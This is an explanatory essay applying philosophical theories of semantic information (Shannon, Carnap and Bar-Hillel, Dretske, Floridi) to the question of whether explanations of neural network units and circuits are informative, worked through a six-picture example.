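# Can theories of semantic information tell informative explanations of neural networks from uninformative ones?

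## What does an explanation of a network's internals say, and how can it be uninformative?

Semantic information is measured by what a statement means. Engineers instead measure syntactic information, which depends only on signals and their probabilities, not on meaning or truth. Philosophers have worked on theories of semantic information since the early 1950s, mostly with ordinary sentences about ordinary things in mind.

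Theories of semantic information could also help assess a newer kind of statement, namely explanations of what a neural network's internals respond to, represent or do. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, now produce hundreds of thousands of these explanations, usually by having a language model write them. Informative and uninformative explanations can look much alike in writing.

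### Activations, units and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. For each input, every part of the network computes a number or a list of numbers, called its activation. Researchers have most often tried to explain neurons, each of which has a single number as its activation. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when that number is positive. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the broader term "unit" for anything in a network that has one activation value per input. On their account, an explanation of a unit is a readable approximation of the function from inputs to activations, and a good one lets a person work out which inputs make the activation high.

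In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta, neuron 8079 of layer 23 has the machine-written description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this neuron on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2, they could flip the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas) on most of the questions. This neuron therefore has both a description of what it responds to and a demonstrated effect on the output.

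A description of what activates a neuron may not explain what the neuron does. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by OpenAI in 2023, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences, and the description "full stops" fits both. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly when OpenAI checked them against the neurons' activity. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and OpenAI considered most of those neurons not very interesting.

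One reason for the poor scores is that a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so no short phrase sums up any one neuron. To try to get around this, researchers train an additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of units called features. It has a large stock of features, but only a few are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. According to Anthropic, the model's developer, it fires on mentions of the bridge in English and on discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader objected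 that when this feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The name comes from the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, and the reader worried that such names make people too confident.

Researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a part of the network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as being about the bridge, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. From here on, "feature" means the part of the network.

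A circuit is a small set of units, with the causal links between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues automatically traced a circuit of 257 neurons. They then picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, with names like "Texas" and "say a capital". Explained in words, the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Suppressing any one of the six groups changed the top answer, except the group for the general notion of a state.

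An explanation can also describe a whole list of activations at one point in a text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers, language models that turn another model's activations into text. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text already contained "rabbit", the rhyme the model later used to end the couplet. The researchers then rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's own activations in the direction of the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

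### Shannon's measure and what it leaves out

The standard theory of syntactic information comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) addresses the problem of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. Shannon granted that messages usually mean something but set their meaning aside: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." An engineer designing a telegraph line needs to know which messages people might send and how probable each one is, but not what the messages are about.

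Shannon's central quantity is entropy. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. A choice between two equally likely messages has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among sixteen has 4. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. For a fixed number of outcomes it is greatest when all of them are equally likely.

The messages can be anything. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* describes a choice between two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A relay with two positions can transmit either, so the choice amounts to one bit. Information in this sense is a property of the range of messages a sender could have chosen, and Weaver warned readers not to confuse it with meaning.

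A meaningless string can even contain more information, by Shannon's measure, than a meaningful sentence of the same length. Shannon drew symbols at random, with equal probability, from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and got strings such as "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Each symbol from such a source has an entropy of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, which is the maximum for 27 symbols, so these 17 characters contain about 81 bits. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 per cent redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what anyone writes. Seventeen characters of English, the length of "the dog is asleep", therefore contain only about 40 bits on average, half as much as the random string.

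Another quantity, now called mutual information, measures how much information one signal carries about another. It is the entropy of the message sent minus the uncertainty about the message that remains once the receiver has the signal, or H(x) − H_y(x) in Shannon's notation. Suppose a source emits 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The mutual information is then 919 bits a second, rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the noise is so bad that the received digits have no connection with the sent ones, about half will still be right by chance, as they would be if the receiver flipped a coin for each digit, but the mutual information is zero.

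### A unit and six pictures

Oikarinen and colleagues use a small invented example that can serve for much of this discussion. A network receives six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One unit fires on the first three and not on the others, so its true description is "pets". We assume here that these six pictures are the only possible inputs. With more pictures, "pets" and "dogs and cats" might apply to different ones, and someone would have to find out which description was right. The unit could either fire or not on each picture, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible firing patterns, exactly one of which is the actual one.

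The table compares the unit's actual pattern (1 for firing, 0 for silence) with the patterns that four labels describe. Here "pets" means that the unit fires on all the pets and on nothing else, and the other labels work the same way. The last column gives the mutual information between label and firing when all six pictures are equally likely.

| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo | Pictures wrong | Mutual information |
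|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual firing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| "pets" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| "dogs" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 bits |
| "wild animals" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 bit |
| "animals" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 bits |

The unit fires half the time, so its mutual information with any label is at most 1 bit. "Wild animals" reaches that maximum although it is wrong about every picture, because anyone who knew the label was reversed could recover the firing perfectly. "Dogs", which is wrong only about the cat, gets less than half a bit. Mutual information depends only on how closely the label and the firing vary together, so a true assertion about the unit and its exact reverse get the same score.

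### Empty, false, off-target, unusable

An explanation of this unit can be uninformative in at least four ways, and several can apply at once. The categories and their names come from this reference, not from the literature.

An explanation is empty if it rules out almost nothing. "The unit fires on at least one picture" excludes one of the 64 possible firing patterns. "The unit fires only on animals" excludes none, since all six pictures show animals. The label "animals" can therefore mislead, because it is ambiguous. If it means "only animals", it is true but empty, and if it means "all animals", as in the table, it picks out a single pattern, which is the wrong one.

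Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write feature descriptions that are too broad or generic. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labels one feature "phrases that convey detailed descriptions and analyses", which would fit a good part of any textbook. But the feature is active only about 0.3 per cent of the time, and it pushes the model towards the words "description", "analysis" and "account", so it probably does something more specific than the label conveys. Another feature is labelled "detailed physical descriptions of animals". That label may be wrong, but it excludes most of what people write.

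An explanation can be false. "Dogs" and "wild animals" each exclude 63 of the 64 patterns, as "pets" does, but the actual pattern is among those they exclude. Verbalizers make errors of this sort. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a verbalizer given a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. The theme is right but the detail is wrong, much as "dogs" is right about five pictures out of six. Whether a nearly right explanation should earn any credit is disputed.

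An off-target explanation describes something other than the network. "The first three pictures show animals that people keep at home" is true and fairly specific, but it would be just as true if the unit had fired on the flamingo alone, or if nobody had ever built the network. Real cases are less clear. The verbalizer's text about the couplet includes remarks on its playful, childish style. The couplet has that style whatever the model does with it, so a reader has to decide whether the remarks describe something the model represents or only the poem.

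An explanation can also be true and on target but still of no use to the reader. Somebody could write out the unit's complete formula, with every weight and multiplication from the pixels to the activation. The formula would give the firing pattern exactly, but hardly anyone could tell from reading it that the unit responds to pets. A computer could easily run it, so whether an explanation is usable depends on who has to use it. This problem arises in practice with circuits. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their own account of the Dallas question uses 23 neurons out of 257. A simpler explanation that is still accurate may not always exist. OpenAI allowed that some neurons behave in ways too complex to describe succinctly, or stand for concepts that people have no words for. A short explanation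 of such a neuron would have to be vague or wrong, and an accurate one might be too long to help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) traces the first detailed theory of semantic information to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who in 1952 measured a sentence's information by the possibilities it rules out, whether or not the sentence is true. Half a century later, Luciano Floridi made truth a requirement. Can either theory separate informative explanations of real networks from those that are empty, false, off-target or unusable? Does a theory that requires truth still help when nobody can independently check whether an explanation is true?

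## Does Bar-Hillel and Carnap's semantic information require truth?

Bar-Hillel and Carnap's semantic information does not require truth. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) wrote that it is "here not meant as implying truth". A false sentence that says a great deal is highly informative in their sense, and they said they were not concerned with whether such a sentence is true or scientifically valuable. Floridi, following Fred Dretske, holds the opposite view, later known as the veridicality thesis, that false semantic information is not information at all. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, notes that Carnap and Bar-Hillel reject this thesis.

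We can therefore use their theory to measure how informative an explanation is before comparing it with the network. This requires only a list of the network's possible states and a probability for each.

### Counting the states a statement rules out

The theory starts from a small artificial language with a finite number of names for individuals and a finite number of predicates, each standing for a property that an individual either has or lacks. Carnap and Bar-Hillel use the example of a census of three people, each male or female and young or old. A state-description specifies every person's sex and whether they are young or old. Each person has one of four possible combinations, so the census has 4³ = 64 state-descriptions.

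A language for describing the unit from the previous section needs six names, one for each picture, and one predicate, "the unit fires on it". It also happens to have 64 state-descriptions, one for each possible firing pattern.

A statement's content consists of the state-descriptions it excludes. To turn content into an amount, one assigns each state-description a probability, with all of them adding up to 1. The probability p(i) of a statement i is then the sum over the state-descriptions in which i holds, and there are two measures:

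cont(i) = 1 − p(i)

inf(i) = −log₂ p(i)

Cont is the share of possible states, weighted by probability, that the statement rules out. Inf expresses the same exclusion in bits. It has the form of Shannon's measure, but p(i) is a logical probability rather than the frequency with which a source sends a message. This logical probability depends on the language and on how one distributes probability over its states before seeing any evidence.

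The simplest choice is to give all 64 patterns the same probability.

| Statement about the unit | Patterns left open | cont | inf | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fires on exactly the pets | 1 | 63/64 | 6 bits | yes |
| It fires on exactly the dogs | 1 | 63/64 | 6 bits | no |
| It fires only on dogs | 4 | 60/64 | 4 bits | no |
| It fires on all the pets, perhaps on more | 8 | 56/64 = 0.875 | 3 bits | yes |
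| It fires on all the dogs, perhaps on more | 16 | 48/64 | 2 bits | yes |
| It fires on something | 63 | 1/64 | 0.02 bits | yes |
| It fires only on animals | 64 | 0 | 0 bits | yes |
| It fires on the cat and does not fire on the cat | 0 | 1 | infinite | no |

The bare label "dogs" could stand for any of three of these statements. They contain 6, 4 and 2 bits, and only the weakest is true. Anyone applying the theory to short labels must first decide which statement each label stands for.

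Readers usually know something already, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel also define relative content, the amount that a statement j adds to a statement i:

cont(j/i) = cont(i and j) − cont(i)

Relative inf works the same way. Suppose someone knows that the unit fires on all the pets and then learns that it is silent on all the wild animals. Each statement alone leaves 8 patterns open and contains 3 bits. Together they leave only the actual pattern and contain 6 bits, so by inf the second statement adds its full 3 bits. By cont it adds only 7/64, although its cont on its own is 56/64, because the first statement had already ruled out 49 of the 56 patterns that the second excludes.

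The cont of two statements taken together equals the sum of their separate conts when they exclude no states in common. The same holds for inf when the statements are probabilistically independent. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found both conditions for additivity plausible but could not satisfy both with one measure. They concluded that people who speak of an "amount of information" have at least two different things in mind.

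### Wordy, empty and false explanations

Both measures rest on one requirement, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel set before defining any numbers. A statement includes the information of another exactly when it logically implies it. Logically equivalent statements must therefore have the same information. Given what the pictures show, "It fires on exactly the pets" is equivalent to a list of the three pictures that activate the unit and the three that don't, so the longer version contains no extra information. Repeating or rewording a statement adds no information either.

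There can be far fewer distinct contents than texts. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five students, one of whom has cheated. Each of ten rules passes cheating from one student to a particular friend, and a learner chooses which rules to switch on. The 1,024 possible selections lead to only ten different conclusions about who cheats. With a set of 40 rules for data on Florentine families, more than a trillion selections yield just 4,104 distinct sets of conclusions. Tiwari and colleagues present such counts as a computable form of the idea behind the 1952 theory.

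Empty explanations also correctly score at or near zero, as do some off-target ones. For example, "The first three pictures show animals that people keep at home" excludes no firing pattern, so it adds no content in a language whose only predicate is about firing. This result depends on the language being that narrow. If the language also had predicates for what the pictures show, and left open which picture shows what, the same sentence would have plenty of content, but none of it would be about the unit.

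Unusable explanations can still count as informative. The unit's complete formula allows only one firing pattern, the same one that "exactly the pets" allows, so it has at least as much content about the firing.

The theory also does not filter out falsehoods. The true statement "exactly the pets" and the false statement "exactly the dogs" have the same cont and the same inf, and nothing else in the theory separates them. A detailed falsehood can even score higher than a cautious truth: "exactly the dogs" has 6 bits, while "all the pets, perhaps more" has 3. The verbalizers described earlier sometimes name a king whom the text never mentions. Naming a particular king excludes more possibilities than saying "some king or other", so the invented name raises the content. Training a verbalizer to maximise content alone would therefore reward it for making things up.

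A false explanation can have higher relative content than a correct one, even when it contradicts the reader's evidence. Suppose the reader has watched the unit fire on the cat, which rules out half of the patterns. "Exactly the pets" then adds 31/64, or 5 bits. "Exactly the dogs" contradicts the observation, so together they exclude every pattern, and the explanation adds 32/64, or an infinite number of bits. A careful reader would reject it as inconsistent with the evidence, but the measures don't include that check.

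### Contradictions and the ideal receiver

A contradiction has more content than any consistent statement because no state of the world satisfies it. In the language of the six pictures, a consistent statement has at most 6 bits, and every contradiction has infinitely many. According to Coghill, Floridi named this result the "Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox". To remove it, Floridi built a theory in which information must be true.

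Carnap and Bar-Hillel defended the result that a contradiction carries the most information. They admitted that it might look strange at first, but replied that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so if we require a statement to include the information of everything it implies, a contradiction must include all the information there is. To avoid the result, one has to make an exception for contradictions, change the logic, or give up that requirement, which works well everywhere else.

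The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the reply troubled philosophers in two ways: it allows information to be false, and it treats such information as the basis of informativeness. A theory can do the first without the second. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, trace the apparent paradox to several assumptions, including that "information" and "informativeness" mean the same thing. Someone who drops that assumption can say that a contradiction has maximal content but informs nobody. Theories that require truth also have puzzles. Ferguson (2015), in *Two paradoxes of semantic information*, constructs two self-referring statements that one kind of truth-requiring theory must classify as both conveying and not conveying information. The 1952 theory handles them without inconsistency.

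For grading explanations, contradictions are a smaller problem than statements that are consistent but false. In a finite language, a program can detect and discard contradictions without looking at the network. Checking the words alone would not reveal that "exactly the dogs" is false.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel suggested thinking of semantic information as what a sentence would convey to an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and draws every consequence of what they know. This receiver would never accept a contradiction, and so could not learn its maximal content. The receiver already knows that 17 × 19 = 323, so the theory assigns that sentence no information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel granted that the sentence might be rather informative to some people, in a psychological sense of "information" that they set aside. They compared their idealisation to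 the theory of ideal gases, which is useful in physics although no actual gas is ideal.

The comparison is fair within limits, but people who read explanations of networks are far from ideal receivers. Much of a good explanation's value comes from sparing them deductions that an ideal receiver makes without effort. This is a difficulty for the theory when the reader already has all of the network's weights, because an ideal receiver could deduce the explanation from them.

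### From six pictures to real explanations

Carnap and Bar-Hillel said their languages were so simple that the results would have only restricted value for the languages of science. The languages can express how many individuals have a property, but not measurable quantities such as length or mass. By contrast, if every sentence of ordinary English counts, there are infinitely many possible worlds to consider, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Jaakko Hintikka later extended the theory to full predicate logic, which allows relations between individuals, but nobody has a list of state-descriptions for a label like "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

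Some real explanations come close to the 1952 format. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) studies explanations that are logical formulas over a fixed set of concepts, such as ((Cat OR Car) AND White). The method applies to image networks, in which a neuron has an activation at each location in a picture. Researchers count the neuron as firing wherever its activation falls within a chosen range, commonly the top 0.5 per cent. They also use images in which every location is labelled with the concepts present there. They then search for the formula that best matches the locations where the neuron fires.

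Here the individuals are locations and the predicate is firing, just as with the six pictures. If each formula is a claim about exactly where the neuron fires, it leaves a single pattern open, and with equal probabilities all the formulas have the same content. The search therefore has to be guided by comparing each formula with the neuron's actual firing. The formula's score is the number of locations where it holds and the neuron fires, divided by the number where it holds, the neuron fires, or both. On the six pictures, "pets" would score 1, "dogs" 2/3 and "wild animals" 0. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when concepts overlap, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from the usual search were not the best available, but the theory would give them the same rating as the better ones.

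Reducing activations to firing and silence also loses detail. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) objects that such formulas cover only a neuron's highest activations and so describe it incompletely. The 1952 theory can be used to measure this incompleteness if the language is richer. Suppose each of the six pictures could produce one of four levels of activation: none, low, medium or high. There are now 4⁶ = 4,096 possible patterns. "High on exactly the pets" leaves 27 of them open, because each wild animal could still produce any of the three lower levels. The statement contains about 7.2 bits, up from 6 before, but a complete description would now contain 12.

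So a statement's content depends on the language, which someone has to choose. If the two dogs counted as a single item, there would be only 32 patterns, and "exactly the pets" would drop to 5 bits. Carnap accepted this dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* quotes him as saying that degree of confirmation, the logical probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, is relative to the language system, "like all semantical concepts". The 1952 report includes a measure of how well a vocabulary suits its users. Someone who moves from New York to San Francisco and keeps using the words "warm", "temperate" and "cold" in the same way will find that nearly every day is temperate, and would do better to change the temperatures that separate them. Similarly, a set of concepts that describes one neuron well may be nearly useless for describing its neighbour.

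Keeping activations as continuous numbers doesn't remove the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally likely, but 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely. Likewise, for an activation between 0 and 1, the statement that it is below one half has a cont of 1/2 if all values of the activation are equally likely, but 3/4 if all values of its square are equally likely.

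Even after the language is fixed, the probabilities must still be chosen. Equal probabilities for all state-descriptions make the arithmetic easy but rule out learning from experience. After the unit has fired on five pictures, the chance that it fires on the sixth is still 1/2. Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered this unacceptable as a final method. They gave special attention to a measure called m*, which favours uniformity. On the six pictures, m* gives a probability of 1/7 to each possible number of firings, from none to six, and divides it equally among the patterns with that number. After five firings, the chance of a sixth rises to 6/7.

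With m*, "exactly the pets" has 7.1 bits and "exactly the dogs" has 6.7. These explanations now differ, but only because there are more ways to pick three pictures out of six than to pick two. "Exactly the wild animals" also picks three, so it also has 7.1 bits, even though it is wrong about every picture.

m* is also not an obvious choice for networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that infinitely many measures allow learning from experience and finds no reason yet to think that m*, Carnap's favourite, is the right one. Like Carnap's other measures, m* treats all individuals alike before any evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this implausible when some of their distinctive properties are already known. Here the individuals are pictures, and we already know that two of them show dogs, so a unit that fires on one will probably fire on the other.

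Background knowledge can make even an "empty" explanation informative. Suppose a reader knows that units of a certain kind fire on about 0.3 per cent of inputs, independently from one input to the next. For this reader, "it fires on something" has a probability of only about 1.8 per cent over six pictures, so it contains 5.8 bits rather than 0.02.

According to *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (2026), logical probabilities are still objective in one respect, because any rational agent who knows the language and the inductive method can reproduce them. Two laboratories could compare the contents of their explanations if they agreed on a language and an inductive method, but no such agreement exists for free-text descriptions.

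If one explanation implies another and not the other way round, it has more content under any choice of probabilities that gives no state a probability of zero. So "exactly the pets" always has more content than "all the pets, perhaps more", which always has more than "something". But neither "exactly the pets" nor "exactly the dogs" implies the other, so which has more content depends on the probabilities. With m*, "exactly the pets" would have more content than "exactly the dogs" even if the unit had fired only on the dogs.

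## What does a truth requirement add, and must the truth be exact?

A truth requirement gives a theory a reason to rank "the unit fires on exactly the pets" above "the unit fires on exactly the dogs", because the first explanation is true and the second is false. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures offered no such reason. But to apply the requirement, we must already know something about how the unit fires. A strict requirement would also rule out most explanations of real networks, which are at best nearly right.

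### Dretske's signals and Floridi's statements

Fred Dretske required information to be true because he wanted to use it to explain knowledge. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he described information as whatever can yield knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so nothing false could count as information. He said false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, point out that he meant only what he called the "nuclear sense" of the word and readily admitted others.

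Dretske was mostly concerned with signals. The philosopher Lundgren quotes him as saying that the information in a signal is "only incidentally related" to any meaning the signal may have. A unit's activation is such a signal, but an explanation of the unit is a statement, and Luciano Floridi offers the fuller theory of true statements.

Floridi, in *How to account for information*, defines semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and veridical data. He counts differences of any kind as data, such as ink marks on white paper, and data are well-formed if they follow the rules of the language. He often writes "truthful" instead of "true", because a map can be truthful even if it sounds odd to call it true. "Exactly the dogs" is well-formed and meaningful but false, so it counts as misinformation about the unit, not information.

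Floridi (2004), in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, also reinterprets cont. He says that it measures the quantity of data in a statement, or "completely uninterpreted information", and he restricts it to statements with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes contradictions. He rejects an easy way to dissolve the paradox about contradictions, which is to say that cont measures what a statement offers someone who knows nothing about the actual situation, while his own measure applies once the situation is known. The two measures would then never conflict, but he objects that both are supposed to measure how rich in information a statement is.

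This would class cont as syntactic, alongside Shannon's entropy, which is hard to accept because working out the cont of "exactly the pets" requires knowing what "pets" means and which pictures show them. Cont is better described as a semantic measure that doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, and Floridi's as one that does.

### Floridi's measure on the six pictures

Floridi's measure gives each statement a discrepancy ϑ, between −1 and 1, from the actual situation. The discrepancy is zero for a statement that describes the situation exactly, negative for false statements, and positive for statements that are true but vague. His example is a small world in which a full description makes six basic claims, so there are 64 possible states. A full description of the unit also makes six basic claims, one for each picture, and his formulas carry over unchanged.

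For a false statement, ϑ = −e/l, where l is the number of basic claims it makes and e is the number of those that are wrong. "Exactly the dogs" makes six claims and is wrong about the cat, so its discrepancy is −1/6. A vague truth contains no errors to count, so Floridi counts the n situations it leaves open, and ϑ = n/64. "All the pets, perhaps more" leaves 8 patterns open, for a discrepancy of 8/64. The degree of informativeness is then

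ι = 1 − ϑ²

which is 1 for an exact description and falls to 0 at both ends of the scale.

| The unit fires on... | True? | ϑ | ι |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the pets | yes | 0 | 1 |
| all the pets, perhaps more | yes | 8/64 | 0.98 |
| exactly the dogs | no | −1/6 | 0.97 |
| all the dogs, perhaps more | yes | 16/64 | 0.94 |
| exactly the cats | no | −2/6 | 0.89 |
| all six animals | no | −3/6 | 0.75 |
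| something | yes | 63/64 | 0.03 |
| only animals | yes | 64/64 | 0 |
| exactly the wild animals | no | −6/6 | 0 |

Several false statements score highly. "Exactly the dogs" gets 0.97, although it isn't information by Floridi's definition, and it beats the true statement "all the dogs, perhaps more". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Floridi distinguishes informativeness from information, and that only information has to be true. In its example, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend, and the false statement "There will be 201 people" is more informative than the true "between 100 and 200 people". The distinction is sensible, but it means the measure does not enforce the truth requirement. Anyone who wants false explanations to get no credit has to check their truth separately.

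Squaring the discrepancy also means that small errors reduce informativeness only slightly. The first wrong picture lowers it by 0.03, and the sixth by 0.31. Floridi wrote that he wanted the first fault to be more damaging than the second, and so on. Another of his measures, the quantity of semantic information, does behave this way for true statements. It equals 1 minus the fraction of the total area under the curve of ι, from 0 to 1, that lies between 0 and ϑ. "All the pets, perhaps more" scores 0.81 on this measure instead of 0.98, and "all the dogs, perhaps more" scores 0.63 instead of 0.94. Floridi left the corresponding quantity for false statements to later work.

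The formulas also give the wrong values at the ends of the scale. Floridi reserves a discrepancy of −1 for contradictions, so every other false statement should score above that. But "exactly the wild animals" is wrong about all six pictures and so gets −1, even though a unit could fire that way. Coghill, who identified this problem, also found that the formula doesn't give contradictions −1. "It fires on the cat and does not fire on the cat" makes two claims, one of which must be true, so its discrepancy is −1/2 and its informativeness is 0.75. Floridi can give it zero informativeness only by stipulation. Cevolani (2011) notes in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information* that the exact truth needs a stipulation as well. It fits one of the 64 possible firing patterns, so the formula for true statements would give it a discrepancy of 1/64 instead of 0.

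Many false statements get no score. D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, points out that e and l are clear only when a statement is a list of basic claims joined by "and". "It fires on at least one wild animal" is false but isn't such a list, so its e and l are unclear. D'Alfonso calculates that Floridi's classes cover 14 types of statement, while a world with 64 states allows 2⁶⁴ propositions. D'Alfonso also objects that a true statement and a half-wrong one can get the same score. On the six pictures, the true statement "it fires on the cat" leaves half of the patterns open and gets 0.75, the same as the half-wrong "it fires on all six animals".

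Coghill proposes a replacement that puts vagueness and error on separate axes. It gives contradictions a score of zero, but it also makes every statement exactly as informative as its denial, so "The unit does not fire on exactly the pets" would get a perfect score. Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Someone who knows which guard is which can learn as much from the liar as from the honest one. Mutual information gave "wild animals" a perfect score for much the same reason. But people who read machine-written explanations usually don't know which ones to reverse.

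### Scoring without the answer

Floridi acknowledges that his measure presupposes "localised omniscience", meaning complete information about the system in question. It is meant to measure how much information a statement contains when its truth or falsity is known, not how much an unchecked statement contains on average. He adds that people compare a statement with other statements they take to be true, at least for the time being, rather than with reality directly. For the unit, the benchmark would be a record of its firing on the six pictures, which is easy to obtain. There may be no comparable record for a verbalizer's account of what a model represents.

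Floridi allows ϑ to be estimated when the situation is unknown. In the six-picture example, if all 64 patterns are equally likely, every complete description has an expected informativeness of 0.71, so the measure separates "exactly the pets" from "exactly the wild animals" no better than cont did. After someone sees the unit fire on the cat, the expected score of "exactly the pets" rises to 0.79 and that of "exactly the dogs" falls to 0.63. Relative content, by contrast, was slightly higher for the description that the observation had refuted. So a truth requirement can help before anyone knows the whole answer, but only when there is some evidence about the network.

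### Does information have to be true?

One of Floridi's two main arguments for the veridicality thesis concerns how the word "false" works. A male constable is both male and a constable, but a false constable isn't a constable. Floridi holds that "false information" works like "false constable", since it is wrong to say that "the Earth has two moons" is both false and information about the Earth's moons. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that this begs the question, because only someone who already accepts the thesis will agree that the sentence can't be both. They say it is both. Lundgren adds that the noun after "false" sometimes still applies, since a false alarm is still an alarm that went off.

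The other argument is about a chemistry manuscript. Burning the manuscript or shuffling its letters destroys the information in it. Suppose someone negates every true sentence, so that "water is H₂O" becomes "water is not H₂O". Floridi thinks that this also destroys the information, but that anyone who counts falsehoods as information has to say that none was lost. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that people who worry about losing information seldom care about the total amount. The manuscript no longer contains its original information, and the replacement is worth less to anyone seeking knowledge. Both losses are real whether or not the veridicality thesis is true.

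Another assumption in the argument is that a statement and its negation contain the same amount of information. Under cont, this is true only if the statement has a probability of one half. "Exactly the pets" rules out 63 of the 64 patterns, while its negation rules out only one. "Water is not H₂O" also leaves open almost everything that water could be. The negation of a precise truth therefore has little content, even in a theory that does not require truth.

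Scarantino and Piccinini base their own case against the thesis on a distinction adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice. Smoke carries natural information about fire because the two reliably occur together. Three rings on a bus bell carry, by convention, the non-natural information that the bus is full. They argue that information of either kind need not be true. If children ring a doorbell and run away, the ring still carries natural information about a visitor, because a visitor is more likely when the bell rings than when it doesn't. Strictly, it carries the information that someone is probably at the door. Non-natural information can be false outright, as when a distracted driver rings three times on a nearly empty bus.

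Explaining a network involves both natural and non-natural information. An activation can carry natural information about the input, while the words that describe it carry non-natural information about the unit. For example, one reader said that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. If the bridge still comes up more often when the feature is active than when it isn't, the activation carries natural information about the bridge. The feature's label can still be false, for instance if it says that the feature responds only to the bridge. So showing that an activation is informative about something does not show that a particular description of the activation is true.

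Scarantino and Piccinini argue that the sciences need a notion of information that includes falsehoods. Psychologists study how people come to believe false information. Computers process data whether or not they are true, and they also process instructions, such as "add these numbers", which are neither true nor false. If information had to be true, psychologists and computer scientists would be wrong about what they study. Fresco and Michael likewise hold that the thesis that information must be true (the veridicality thesis) is false if information is to help explain human cognition.

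Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson defended Floridi against earlier critics of this sort. As Scarantino and Piccinini present his defence, "information" covers a jumble of concepts in ordinary language, so no single theory could fit all its uses, and failing to fit some is no objection to Floridi's theory. Scarantino and Piccinini accept the premise, but reply that they are concerned with a central role of information in explaining cognition, not stray usage. They also concede that a truth requirement can be useful for particular purposes, such as analysing knowledge.

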